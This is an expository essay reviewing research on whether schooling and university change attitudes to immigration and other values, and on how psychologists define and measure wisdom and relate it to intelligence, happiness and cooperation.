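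A reform in Norway added two years of compulsory schooling and mainly affected the least educated. In *Does education affect immigration attitudes?*, Finseraas, Skorge and Strøm (2018) found no significant difference in attitudes to immigration between people schooled under the old system and the new one. They suggest that if education affects these attitudes, it probably does so at other stages of education.

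MIDEM's *More educated more pro immigration* (2025), a policy paper from a German research center on migration, describes the evidence as mixed. One possible reason is that the studies asked different questions, and someone can worry about immigration without wanting to stop it. Politics may also matter. Cavaille and Marshall suggest that schooling might help people resist anti-immigrant campaigns, in which case it would have little effect until a party runs one. The British evidence for this is inconsistent. After UKIP became prominent, people affected by the 1947 reform were less hostile to immigration on several measures, but the 1972 reform still had no clear effect.

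The content of the extra year may be another reason for the effect, and a year spent on other subjects might not have had it. Margaryan and colleagues report that the German states used the ninth year mainly for civic education and preparation for work. In North Rhine-Westphalia, official plans made political education a central part of that year.

### Broader values

Even where schooling reduces opposition to immigration, it may not make people care more about others. Among more than 28,000 people, Cavaille and Marshall found that those affected by the reforms were no more likely to identify with someone who wants everyone in the world to be treated equally, or with someone who tries to understand people different from herself. In France, there was also no change in views on homosexuality, abortion, the death penalty or whether women should stay at home.

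These results are more precise than the British ones but don't rule out a small effect. If the reforms added about 0.3 years of schooling, an extra year could have moved answers about equal treatment by up to roughly 0.17 points in either direction on a six-point scale. Another French survey asked whether people would be uncomfortable with a migrant from the European Union as a doctor, neighbor, boss or son-in-law, and the reform again made no difference. But most people were already comfortable, so there was little room for improvement, and the survey didn't ask about migrants from poorer countries.

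d’Hombres and Nunziata found that schooling made people more tolerant of diversity and more likely to think that immigration benefits their country, but had no effect on altruism or the desire for equality. This fits the idea that school changes what people believe about immigration more than how much they care about other people.

Schooling may also make people more relaxed about immigration by helping them get better jobs. d'Hombres and Nunziata estimated that an extra year of schooling reduced the chance of being unemployed, on a short-term contract or dependent on welfare by about 10 percentage points. But schooling also changed the attitudes of people in occupations with few immigrants, who had less reason to fear competition. In Germany, Margaryan and colleagues found that schooling had no clear benefit to income or employment, although people did become more trusting. So job security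 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

School can change other political opinions too. Omer Solodoch's *The Effect of Education on Support for International Trade* examined reforms in 18 countries and found that extra schooling substantially and durably increased support for freer trade. A person might support trade because he learned the arguments for it or because his qualifications let him profit from it, and neither would make him kinder.

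### Do universities make people liberal?

The school-leaving age doesn't directly affect university attendance, which is voluntary. Researchers have therefore compared graduates with their own siblings, as in the studies of crime and politics.

In *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, Simon (2022) compared siblings using British household surveys from 1994 to 2020. This reduced the estimated effect of higher education on cultural attitudes by at least 70% compared with conventional methods, and the remaining effect was not always in a liberal direction. Simon concludes that most of the link exists because people from certain kinds of homes are more likely both to hold liberal values and to go to university.

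Some of the remaining difference may have little to do with studying. LSE's *The liberalising effect of university study is overstated* points out that graduates earn more and are more likely to have jobs, and that security might shape their views.

Identical twins allow a stricter comparison because they also share their genes. In *Educational Attainment Has a Causal Effect on Economic, But Not Social Ideology*, Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2021) compared Danish twins with different amounts of education. Education seemed to affect the twins' economic views, but its link with their social views seemed to come from genes and upbringing. In a more recent twin study of authoritarian attitudes, 28% of the link with education remained after the researchers accounted for genes and shared upbringing. This is close to the upper limit that Simon found for cultural attitudes.

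These comparisons could underestimate the effect of university. A student who comes home with new ideas may persuade her brother, which would make the two more similar even though university changed them both. Errors in recording education also matter more within families, because siblings usually have similar amounts of it. But the comparisons could also overestimate the effect, because siblings who make different choices about university often differed already. The more intelligent sibling tends to be more liberal, as in the Minnesota families, and is probably more likely to get a degree.

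In *Does university make you more liberal?*, Scott (2022) avoided some of these problems by comparing people with their younger selves. He used a study that has followed people born in Britain in one week of 1970 and asked about their political views at 16 and several times as adults. If future graduates were 0.2 standard deviations less prejudiced than others at 16 and 0.5 less prejudiced at 30, Scott's method would attribute only the increase of 0.3 to the degree, because the gap at 16 can't be an effect of university.

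Scott found that getting a degree made people less authoritarian and less racially prejudiced. It also moved them to the right on economic questions such as redistribution. Some of his analyses adjusted for parents' class and education, the mother's authoritarianism, and the child's reading and mathematics ability at age 10, so childhood ability probably doesn't explain the results.

His method assumes that graduates' views would have changed in the same way as everyone else's if they hadn't gone to university. This could be wrong, since a teenager who is starting to question his parents' views may be especially keen to leave home and study. Also, only 1,520 of the more than 17,000 people who joined the study at birth answered all the necessary questions. Scott repeated the analysis with statistical estimates of the missing answers, but these can't fully make up for the people who dropped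 out.

Scott and Simon may disagree less than they seem to, because a degree could have a small effect while most of the difference between graduates and others comes from their families. If liberal parents affect their children's views mainly after 16, Scott's method would count that influence as an effect of university, while Simon's would not.

Scott cites other research in which results depended on what and where students studied. American students who studied humanities or social sciences became more morally progressive, while those at colleges with many rich students moved to the right on economics. Classmates may have influenced this second group as much as courses did.

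### Are educated people just hiding their prejudice?

None of these methods can show whether people become less prejudiced or only learn to sound less prejudiced. If schools teach children which opinions are respectable, an extra year of school could reduce hostile answers without changing anyone's mind. Universities could have the same effect on graduates but not on siblings who didn't attend, so comparing siblings doesn't rule it out.

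Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "Immigration should stop completely." Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of people must agree with the sensitive one. If only 25% agree with it when asked directly, some people are hiding their opinion.

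Using this method, Alexander Janus (2010) found in *The Influence of Social Desirability Pressures on Expressed Immigration Attitudes* that more Americans wanted to restrict immigration than would admit it, especially among college graduates and liberals. This suggests that ordinary surveys exaggerate how much education reduces hostility to immigrants. But list experiments are imprecise because the answers to the harmless statements add noise, and estimates for smaller groups such as graduates are particularly uncertain.

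There is also evidence against the idea that educated people hide their prejudice. Scott cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Graeme Blair and colleagues, which suggests that prejudiced people in the ethnic majority are generally comfortable admitting it in anonymous surveys. He also cites a 2009 study of racial prejudice in politics, in which educated people seemed to feel less need to conceal their views. His own data came from self-completed questionnaires, which people tend to answer more honestly than an interviewer's questions.

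The extra year of school under the reforms changed what people said about immigration, but had no measurable effect on what they said about homosexuality or equal treatment. If the extra year mainly taught people to give respectable answers, we might expect all three to have changed. But views about immigrants might be more embarrassing to admit than the others, so this doesn't settle the matter.

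Learning to hide prejudice could still have some value. D'Hombres and Nunziata argue that even insincere political correctness would help people live together. A landlord who is ashamed of his prejudice may treat a foreign tenant better than one who is proud of it. But he is still likely to discriminate when nobody can find out, and we wouldn't say his values had improved.

### Teaching intolerance

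Schools can also teach less tolerant attitudes. Margaryan and colleagues describe how the Nazi government brought syllabuses and teaching materials in Germany largely under national control after 1933. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to see whether the effects had lasted half a century after the regime fell. Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Among them, the share with extreme views about Jews was two to three times as high as in the whole population.

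School was not the only cause, since the same children belonged to the Hitler Youth and grew up with Nazi radio and films. The effect also depended on what people around them already believed. It was strongest in districts where many people had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

A textbook reform in China gives clearer evidence about the effect of lessons themselves. The government introduced new high-school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, starting in different years in different provinces. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones. The government had stated what it wanted students to believe, so the researchers could check whether it succeeded, and they found that it often did. Students who had used the new books thought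 more highly of how China is governed and were more skeptical of free markets, although the evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

All these students had spent about the same time in school, so the difference must come from what they studied there. Similarly, only the students who had studied meat ethics ate less meat. Scott also cites an international comparison in which the link between education and tolerance depended on the strength of a country's liberal-democratic tradition. If schools mostly pass on their society's values, education should make people more tolerant in tolerant societies and might make them less tolerant elsewhere.

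A supporter of idealization could reply that Nazi schools taught falsehoods, so their students didn't really know more. This is fair, because someone who learned the truth about Jews would have had to give up much of what the Nazis taught him. The reply is less helpful when a textbook influences students through the facts it emphasizes. Two students could each learn only true things about markets, one mainly about growth and the other mainly about exploitation, and come to different conclusions about what is fair. Teaching them the missing facts might bring them closer together, but someone would still have to decide which facts to teach first and how much attention each deserves.

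## What do psychologists mean by wisdom, and can they measure it?

Someone whose beliefs about markets are all true may still give some of those beliefs too much weight. Weighing facts properly takes judgment, which is part of what people ordinarily mean by wisdom. Psychologists began serious research on wisdom around 1980. They have since proposed several definitions, and people who score high on one test of wisdom often don't on another. We need to know what researchers mean by the word, and what their tests measure, before asking whether wiser people have better values.

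We can compare the definitions by applying them to a family disagreement. Maria and Daniel disagree about where their father should live. He is 82, lives alone and has fallen twice this year. Maria lives nearby and checks on him every day. She wants him to sell his house and move into a care home. Daniel lives abroad and thinks their father should stay where he is, which is also what their father wants. The care home's fees would use up most of what Maria and Daniel expect to inherit.

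### Four models of wisdom

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development developed the Berlin model, which defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult matters of life. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) lists the model's five criteria. Two are knowing facts about life and knowing how to deal with its problems. The other three are seeing a problem in the context of a person's whole life, accepting that people have different values, and recognizing and managing uncertainty. Suppose an elderly father has fallen and his children are deciding whether he should leave his home. A wise adviser would know how old people tend to react to leaving home and how to raise the subject. The adviser would also see that the father may value independence more than safety, and that nobody knows whether he will fall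 again.

Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998) focuses more on the solution than on the knowledge behind it. A wise solution serves a common good by balancing the interests of everyone involved, including the wider community, over the short and long term. It also balances adapting to a situation, changing it and leaving it. The father could adapt by wearing an alarm, change the house by moving his bedroom downstairs, or leave. Sternberg's theory adds a moral aim, since an adviser could meet the Berlin criteria without wanting a good outcome for everyone.

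Monika Ardelt objected that the Berlin model described wise knowledge instead of wise people and neglected feelings. Her model has three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is a desire to understand the truth, especially about oneself and other people. The reflective dimension is a willingness to see things from different perspectives, and the compassionate dimension is sympathetic love for others. A wise Maria would want to know why she resents Daniel so much, even if the answer embarrassed her, and would care how he felt.

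Compassion is an attractive addition, but in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (2021), Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues ask why Ardelt chose it and not, say, anger at injustice, and whether it would override every other emotion. If Maria's compassion for her father always came first, she might never stand up for herself.

Judith Glück and her colleagues proposed the MORE model to explain how people become wise. They argue that people can grow wiser from difficult experiences if they have four resources: an ability to manage uncertainty and events they can't control, openness to new perspectives, a habit of reflecting deeply, and sensitivity to emotions combined with skill in regulating them. Maria and Daniel could have the same quarrel, and only the one willing to think about it honestly would learn much from it.

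### The common wisdom model

In July 2019 the Wisdom Task Force, a group of researchers led by Igor Grossmann, met in Toronto to work out what the competing definitions had in common. They drew on a survey that, according to *Wisdom in the digital age*, explored how psychologists and other scientists who study wisdom understand it and make it measurable. The two most common features were moral aspirations and certain kinds of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The Task Force combined them in the common wisdom model, which it published in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020).

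The first half of the model is perspectival metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking by taking, comparing and balancing several points of view. It has four components:

- *Intellectual humility.* Maria admits that she doesn't know how likely another fall is, and that she may favor the care home partly because she is tired of visiting every day.
- *Considering different perspectives.* She thinks about how the move looks to her father, who would lose his neighbors, and to Daniel, who sees him only on cheerful visits. She also asks how each choice might look in five years.
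- *Adapting to the context.* A friend's mother was happy in a care home, but she loved company and Maria's father doesn't.
- *Balancing and integrating viewpoints.* Maria suggests that their father stay at home for six months with a paid carer, and that they agree now on what would make them reconsider.

Maria's thinking about care homes becomes metacognitive when she checks how she is reaching her opinion and what she may have missed. She could think hard about care homes without doing either.

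The second half, moral aspirations, consists of three aims that Journal Entries' *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann* quotes from the Task Force's article. The first is to balance one's own interests with those of others. Daniel would not let his inheritance decide where his father lives, but he could admit that he cares about the money. The second is to pursue truth, so he would tell his father plainly what the doctor said about the risk of another fall. The third is an orientation toward shared humanity. Daniel would remember that Maria and the paid carer have lives beyond solving his family's problem.

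The Task Force thinks each half depends on the other, because moral aims give people a reason to reflect, and reflection helps them apply those aims and resist selfish impulses. If Daniel were good at seeing other perspectives but had no moral aims, he might use that skill to find the argument most likely to make Maria feel guilty. If Maria meant well but never questioned herself, she might force her father to move for his own good.

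Including moral aims in the definition makes it harder to find out whether better thinking produces better values. If researchers call people wise only when they have moral aims, wise people have better values partly by definition. Ardelt's model has the same problem, since people who score high on a test that gives points for compassion will tend to be kind. To learn whether perspectival metacognition improves people's values, researchers have to measure the two separately.

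### Reasoning wisely and behaving badly

In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) argues that the common model describes wise reasoning well but leaves out part of what people need to behave wisely. She has studied wisdom for more than 20 years and says she can give a wise answer to someone else's problem, but that she sometimes yells and slams doors, or at least wants to, during family conflicts and useless meetings.

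Her main complaint is that the model has no component for empathy or for regulating emotions. She gives the example of a mother who wants to learn from a quarrel with her teenage daughter. The mother would have to ask how she made the argument worse and whether her dreams for her daughter distort how she sees the girl. These questions threaten her belief that she is a good mother, so it is easier to blame puberty. She may be able to see her daughter's side and still avoid doing so because it hurts.

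Glück also criticizes the Task Force for building its model from features that most researchers agreed on, which could have excluded important ones that only some of them study. In an earlier survey, from 2010, 30 experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics to wisdom from 1 to 9. Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge had the highest average, 8.8, but empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0.

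Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied to Glück and other critics in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*. Kristjánsson and colleagues report that Grossmann's group argued that perspectival metacognition already covers emotion regulation, and that empathy is more or less the same as taking another person's perspective. The Task Force had also explained that only a few of the researchers it surveyed thought emotional intelligence was necessary for wisdom, and none thought it was sufficient.

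The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because one asked what is important and the other what is necessary. A good memory is important for a lawyer, but a forgetful lawyer who takes careful notes can still be excellent. The other part of the reply is less convincing, because Maria might understand exactly why Daniel is worried and still shout at him.

Some of the model's supporters have since moved closer to Glück's position. In his encyclopedia article *Wisdom* (2024), Grossmann includes regulating emotions among the things that wise people do, although he still treats it as an open question whether empathy is part of wisdom. Nic Weststrate, who helped write the common model, proposed another with Glück in 2022. In their model, people need knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection, but they can make full use of these in a difficult situation only if they stay curious, calm and concerned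 about others. If Maria were angry, for example, she might be unable to use what she knows about resolving conflicts.

This is plausible, but psychologists have little direct evidence for it. Glück wrote in 2020 that no researchers had put people into real difficulties to see how wisely they behaved. Most of what they know about wise behavior comes from asking people what they consider wise, or asking them to recall times when they or someone else acted wisely.

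### Practical wisdom

Kristjánsson and colleagues think that psychologists should make more use of an older idea, Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Aristotle distinguished it from theoretical wisdom, which concerns unchanging things such as the laws of physics, and from cleverness, which is skill in achieving any goal, good or bad. In their modern version, practical wisdom has four functions:

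- *Noticing what matters morally.* Maria realizes that she and Daniel are discussing their father in front of him as if he weren't there.
- *Deciding between virtues that conflict.* She has to be honest about her father's health without being cruel.
- *Having a general idea of a good life.* Kristjánsson and colleagues call this a "blueprint", and it might remind her that a good life involves more than safety.
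- *Bringing emotions into line with reason.* Maria is furious that Daniel ignored her calls, then learns that he was in the hospital. If she is wise, her anger will fade because it no longer fits the facts, and she won't have to suppress it.

They have two main objections to the common model. One is that perspectival metacognition gives people no motive to act. Maria can use it to work out how Daniel sees the situation, but not whether he sees it correctly or why she should do anything about it. In their own model, the motive comes partly from the emotions that belong to virtues, such as a desire for people to get what they deserve, and partly from wanting to live well.

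The common model's moral aspirations might supply a motive, but Kristjánsson and colleagues also object that these are too vague. Balancing Maria's interests with her father's could mean counting them equally, putting the weaker person first or finding a compromise halfway between them. These approaches could lead to different decisions about the care home, and the model doesn't specify which to use. Kristjánsson and colleagues add that the Task Force repeated the aspirations in its reply to critics without making them more specific.

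The Task Force was divided about morality, though it described the differences as minor. Ardelt, who was a member, wanted more emphasis on compassionate love. Justin Brienza doubted that wisdom requires moral grounding at all. Grossmann took a position between them and acknowledged that the moral half needed more work. But the disagreement matters a great deal, because a selfish person could be wise on Brienza's view but not on Ardelt's.

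Practical wisdom also has problems. Its blueprint requires some account of a good life, and people disagree about that. Maria might put safety first while her father puts independence first. A more detailed account would give them more guidance, but fewer people would accept it. Other critics doubt that one trait could perform all four functions, or that psychologists need the concept when existing ones serve the same purpose. Kristjánsson and colleagues are also comparing the common model with one they developed, and they acknowledged that practical wisdom had not yet generated rigorous quantitative research. *Phronesis* now has a validated test, according to *Intelligence and Moral Development*, so researchers can begin to check whether it predicts conduct better than competing concepts do.

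### Understanding other minds

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for working out what other people think and feel. The Task Force deliberately left it out of perspectival metacognition, which it defined as thinking about one's own thoughts. *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) argues that nobody can consider different viewpoints without theory of mind.

Lees and Young discuss the Task Force's example of a traveler who is bringing the rings to a friend's wedding but has no train ticket, and could steal one from a distracted stranger who looks rich. According to the Task Force, an unwise person would just apply the rule against stealing, while a wiser one would also consider loyalty to the friend. Lees and Young ask how the traveler would realize that loyalty was at stake without imagining how the friend would feel. They also doubt that the example involves metacognition,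 since weighing loyalty against honesty may be the same kind of thinking as weighing taste against health when ordering lunch.

Leaving out theory of mind also leaves out how accurately people judge others' thoughts and feelings. Maria could think carefully about Daniel's motives and decide that he wants the money, when he is actually afraid that their father will die among strangers. Lees and Young suggest testing whether wise people make these judgments more accurately, and they knew of no study that had done so.

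The Task Force replied that its model already includes empathy, as perspective-taking. This does not fit easily with its original article, because Lees and Young count empathy as part of theory of mind, which the article had kept separate.

They also find the link between the two halves of the model unclear. In some passages, a person could seemingly have one half without the other. In others, moral aims lead people to reflect, or reflection has to come first. This affects how we might make people wiser. If reflection produces moral aims, it could be enough to teach people to reflect. If the two are independent, teaching reflection might only make people better at manipulating others.

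### Three ways to measure wisdom

The oldest method is to have judges rate what people say about a difficult problem. In the Berlin test, people think aloud about a situation such as a 15-year-old girl wanting to leave home immediately, and trained judges score their answers on the model's five criteria. Someone would probably score low for saying only that girls of that age belong at home, and higher for asking whether she is in danger, considering how her family's culture might matter and suggesting a trial stay with an aunt.

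In *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, two trained students read transcripts of advice about a life dilemma and rated each one for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. The researchers then added up the ratings to give each transcript a score. The study reports good agreement between the two raters, with a reliability above 0.82 on every criterion, but this shows only that they applied the criteria in the same way. A fluent speaker may also find it easier to mention all the right considerations, whether or not he would act on them.

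Questionnaires are a cheaper way to measure wisdom. Ardelt's has 39 statements, including "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone." Agreeing with some others, such as "Ignorance is bliss", lowers the wisdom score. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40 statements and also covers humor, with items such as "I can chuckle at personal embarrassments." Both ask people what they are generally like, which may not tell us how they behave in the rare situations that most require wisdom.

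The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Brienza developed with Grossmann and others, instead measures how people reasoned about one real conflict. Maria would recall her quarrel with Daniel and then say how far 21 statements applied to her, such as "Put myself in the other person's shoes." According to the University of Chicago's *Wisdom in the News*, the scale covers intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, consideration of several viewpoints, and the search for compromise. It doesn't measure compassion or honesty, so researchers can use it to test whether people who reason this way also have good values, without assuming that they do.

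A high score doesn't guarantee that someone reasoned well because, as Grossmann points out, many questionnaires can't measure whether a strategy suited the situation. For example, a man who gave a swindler the benefit of the doubt and then looked for a compromise might get an excellent score.

### Do the measures agree?

Two quite different sets of intelligence tests rank people in much the same order, but tests of wisdom don't. Glück and Weststrate report that wisdom tests seldom correlate above 0.30 with each other, even when they use the same method. The Bremen test in the table is an interview in which people describe what they are like as a friend, and judges rate their insight into their own lives.

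| What researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Berlin and Bremen tests (both rated by judges) | 0.27 |
| Ardelt's questionnaire and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | 0.26 |
| Ardelt's questionnaire and the Berlin test | 0.25 |
| Ratings of the same life stories by Ardelt's and the Berlin criteria | 0.72 |

With a correlation of 0.26, about 58% of people in the top half on one questionnaire would be in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. Measurement error can't explain much of this disagreement. Even if each questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.7, correcting for that error would raise the correlation to just 0.37.

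Glück and Weststrate think the tests capture different parts of the same thing, rather than different things. They compare wisdom researchers to the blind men in an Indian story, who each touch a different part of an elephant and describe a different animal. Their best evidence is in the last row of the table. People took four wisdom tests and also described a serious conflict and another difficult event from their lives. Judges then rated these stories by the criteria of four different models of wisdom. Scores on the original tests mostly correlated below 0.30 with each other, but the ratings of the stories correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80. Untrained students who rated the stories by their own ideas of wisdom also largely agreed with the judges, with correlations above 0.60.

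This suggests that the definitions have more in common than the tests do. But the judges all rated the same stories, and a thoughtful, articulate storyteller might impress them on any criteria. People may also describe their own behavior more favorably than others would. The result therefore shows that people recognize similar stories as wise, not that the storytellers acted wisely. The existing tests still aren't interchangeable, so when researchers report that wise people are happier or kinder, we need to know which test they used.

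### What is self-reported humility worth?

Humility is especially hard to measure by asking people about themselves. Suppose that after the quarrel Maria wonders whether she listened to Daniel, and gives herself 2 out of 5 for considering his opinion. Daniel never doubts that he was fair and gives himself a 5. The questionnaire would wrongly rank Daniel above Maria. Glück and Weststrate think this may be a general problem, since wise people may be more aware of their own faults and rate themselves lower. Other people may choose the answer that sounds good.

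Self-reported humility also correlates unevenly with other measures of wisdom. Humility scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale correlate at 0.35 with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, 0.15 with Ardelt's questionnaire and 0.03 with a questionnaire about self-transcendence, or feeling connected to others and to something larger than oneself. If people were mainly flattering themselves on every questionnaire, we would expect all three correlations to be substantial. But the low correlations also give us little reason to think that people who report being humble are wise in other ways.

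Questions about particular actions probably work better than questions about character, because people can easily agree that they are open-minded but find it harder to claim falsely that they "double-checked whether the other person's opinions might be correct" in a quarrel they remember well. Researchers could also ask Daniel whether Maria listened to him.

Self-reports may be more useful for following one person over time. If Maria always overrates her humility by one point, an increase from 3 to 4 still reflects a real change. This wouldn't work if she had just taken a course on the value of humility, because she might only have learned to give humbler-sounding answers.

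### Is wisdom one stable trait?

Calling someone wise suggests that they have a lasting quality that shows in most of what they do. *Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by following 499 North American adults for a year. Participants repeatedly recalled difficult experiences and reported how much their reasoning had shown the four features in the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale: humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective-taking and the search for compromise.

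If wisdom were a single trait, one underlying quality should explain why these features go together, as general intelligence is often thought to explain why scores on different mental tests do. In a network model, the features are separate but connected. Once Maria admits that she may be wrong, for example, she might be more likely to ask Daniel what he thinks, and his answer might suggest a compromise. Smith and colleagues found that a network model fitted the data better than models with underlying traits. This is evidence against treating wisdom as a single quantity, though it doesn't prove that humility causes perspective-taking.

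The features were also less stable over the year than personality traits or well-being. Some of this instability must come from the events, since a quarrel may leave more room for compromise than an illness does. This supports the researchers' view that wise reasoning depends on the situation. The features could still be partly stable, so some people may reason wisely more often than others.

Finally, the patterns across people differed from the patterns within each person, as they do for speed and accuracy. So even if humble people are more willing to compromise, we can't assume that Maria will compromise more when she becomes humbler.

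Smith and colleagues did find one pattern that might help explain how people change. People who reported more distress than usual, and more self-distancing (thinking about their situation as an outside observer would), also reported more of the wise features three months later. Social support and how people appraised the event showed no such pattern. Perhaps distress gives people a reason to rethink things and self-distancing makes it bearable. But the study was not an experiment, and it relied entirely on self-reports. People who describe themselves as detached may also be inclined to describe themselves as humble.

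These results fit a wider shift in the field, described by Grossmann and Weststrate in *Navigating the Unknown*, from studying rare wise people to studying the processes behind sound judgment. Grossmann has also suggested that wisdom may belong to people and their surroundings together, not to individuals alone. For example, Maria might reason wisely with a brother who listens to her and badly with one who shouts.

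## Does wise reasoning differ from intelligence, and does it lead to better conduct?

Tests of wisdom correlate only weakly with tests of intelligence, though the results vary with the wisdom test. We might expect a stronger correlation, since a wise person has to follow arguments and learn from experience. If wisdom did depend heavily on intelligence, making people more intelligent would also make most of them wiser. The choice of wisdom test matters even more when we ask whether wise people treat others better.

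### Are wise people just intelligent?

Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples and found an average of 0.12. The average was 0.15 for tests in which judges rate what people say about a problem, but only 0.03 for questionnaires, which could easily be due to chance. Of the individual tests, only the Berlin test had a statistically significant correlation with intelligence, at 0.22.

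The link also depends on the kind of intelligence. Wisdom correlated at 0.21 with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, but at only 0.07 with tests of abstract reasoning, memory and speed. Perhaps people who learn many words and facts also learn a lot about life, or perhaps judges are more impressed by people who express themselves well.

Groups that do better on intelligence tests can do worse at wise reasoning. People of higher social class tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, found that people of lower social class reasoned more wisely about conflicts with others. The difference remained after they adjusted for IQ, but it didn't extend to conflicts in wider society.

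### Is some intelligence necessary?

Many researchers think that wisdom requires some intelligence but that intelligence isn't enough to make someone wise. The two could therefore be only weakly correlated. Suppose nobody in the bottom fifth for intelligence is wise, and one in ten people above that level is, regardless of how intelligent they are. The correlation between intelligence and being wise would then be only about 0.10, even though nobody could be wise without some intelligence.

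The same correlation could arise if each increase in intelligence made people very slightly wiser. The difference matters because if intelligence is only a necessary condition for wisdom, making someone of average intelligence cleverer would not make them wiser. Researchers have to look at the whole pattern of scores to tell the two possibilities apart. If intelligence is necessary, almost nobody should score low for intelligence and high for wisdom, while many people should do the reverse. This is hard to check in samples of students, because few of them score low for intelligence.

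Glück and Scherpf addressed the hypothesis in a 2022 paper on nonlinear relationships between intelligence and wisdom. Glück and Weststrate cite this work among studies in which intelligence correlated more strongly with tests of wisdom's cognitive side than with tests of its other parts. So even if wise thinking requires some intelligence, compassion or calm might require less.

### Are wise reasoners happier?

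In *A route to well-being* (2013), Igor Grossmann and colleagues compared how well wisdom and intelligence predict well-being. They interviewed a random sample of Americans about social conflicts and rated how wisely each person reasoned. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with life, had better relationships, felt fewer negative emotions and brooded less. Intelligence did not predict well-being among the 241 participants, according to Progress Focused's *Wisdom is associated with well-being* (2016).

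Both findings are less certain than they seem. When Dong and colleagues combined studies that used Grossmann's rated test, test scores had a correlation of −0.01 with happiness and life satisfaction (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.14). The correlation with life satisfaction alone was 0.12, which could also be due to chance. For intelligence, Scientific American's *Can Intelligence Buy You Happiness?* describes a study in Belgrade in which people with higher IQs reported better relationships, more self-acceptance and a stronger sense of purpose.

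Wisdom correlates much more strongly with happiness when it is measured by questionnaire, at 0.33 on average. But some wisdom questionnaires include items that come close to asking about happiness. One measures wisdom partly by whether people agree that "My peace of mind is not so easily upset as it used to be." People who agree are likely to report being happy too, whether or not they are wise.

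### When kindness is part of the test

The same problem arises with moral character when a test such as Ardelt's gives people points for compassion. Glück points out a related circularity in how researchers check their tests. They look at whether scores correlate with what they expect to accompany wisdom, but those expectations come partly from their own theories of wisdom. A researcher who is sure that wise people are compassionate may keep a test because its scores correlate with compassion and discard one whose scores don't.

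These expectations may also be political. In 2008, researchers at an Austrian university asked the public to nominate wise people, shortly after the death of Jörg Haider, a right-wing nationalist who had governed the university's province. Some of the nominees had been close to Haider, whom the researchers would never have considered wise. Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019) therefore asked, in *Wisdom and value orientations*, whether people just project their own values onto the wise.

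In one of their studies, 160 students rated how important various values were to themselves and to the wisest person they could think of. Left-wing students gave equality and justice much higher ratings for the wise person than right-wing students did. But the two groups largely agreed that wise people care about those close to them and think for themselves. Left-wing students imagined the wise person as more respectful of tradition than they were themselves, so they weren't only describing themselves. Only 23 of the students were right-wing, which limits the comparison.

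To find out what wise people value, researchers gave 170 people a survey of values and six tests of wisdom. Several of the tests did not correlate with any value. The positive correlations were with concern for others, independence and respect for tradition.

We can reduce the circularity by using tests that leave out compassion. The table shows how five tests correlate with agreeableness and with social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. The figures come from the meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues.

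| Test of wisdom | Agreeableness | Social desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Grossmann's rated test | 0.04 | no figure |
| Berlin test | 0.04 | no figure |

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale and Grossmann's rated test come closest to measuring only perspectival metacognition, the half of the common wisdom model that concerns thinking. The link with agreeableness is much weaker on these tests. The link that remains on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale may partly reflect that people rated both their own reasoning and their own personality. Empathy shows a similar pattern. *How to measure wisdom* reports that it correlates at 0.26 to 0.39 with three wisdom questionnaires, but at −0.01 with the Berlin test.

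Some contrary evidence comes from research by Ute Kunzmann and Paul Baltes, cited by Glück and colleagues. Wiser people in that research put more effort into their friends' well-being, society and the environment, and less into living a pleasurable life. Even the narrower tests are not entirely free of values, since they give credit for seeking compromise.

### A test with money at stake

Agreeableness scores only reflect how people describe themselves, so a better test is whether wise reasoners behave more generously. Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017) tested this with a public goods game in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*. Four strangers each received 40 cents and decided how much to put into a shared pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four.

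If every player put in all 40 cents, each would finish with 80. But a player who kept his 40 cents while the others put in all of theirs would finish with 100, and the others would finish with 60 each. Every cent a player puts in costs him half a cent overall, whatever the others do. The game lasts only one round, so foresight gives him no selfish reason to cooperate, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

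Earlier experiments had suggested that people give less when they stop to think. Grossmann and colleagues suspected that this depends on how they think. Stopping to think may make people give less if they consider only their own gain, but may not if they consider the whole group.

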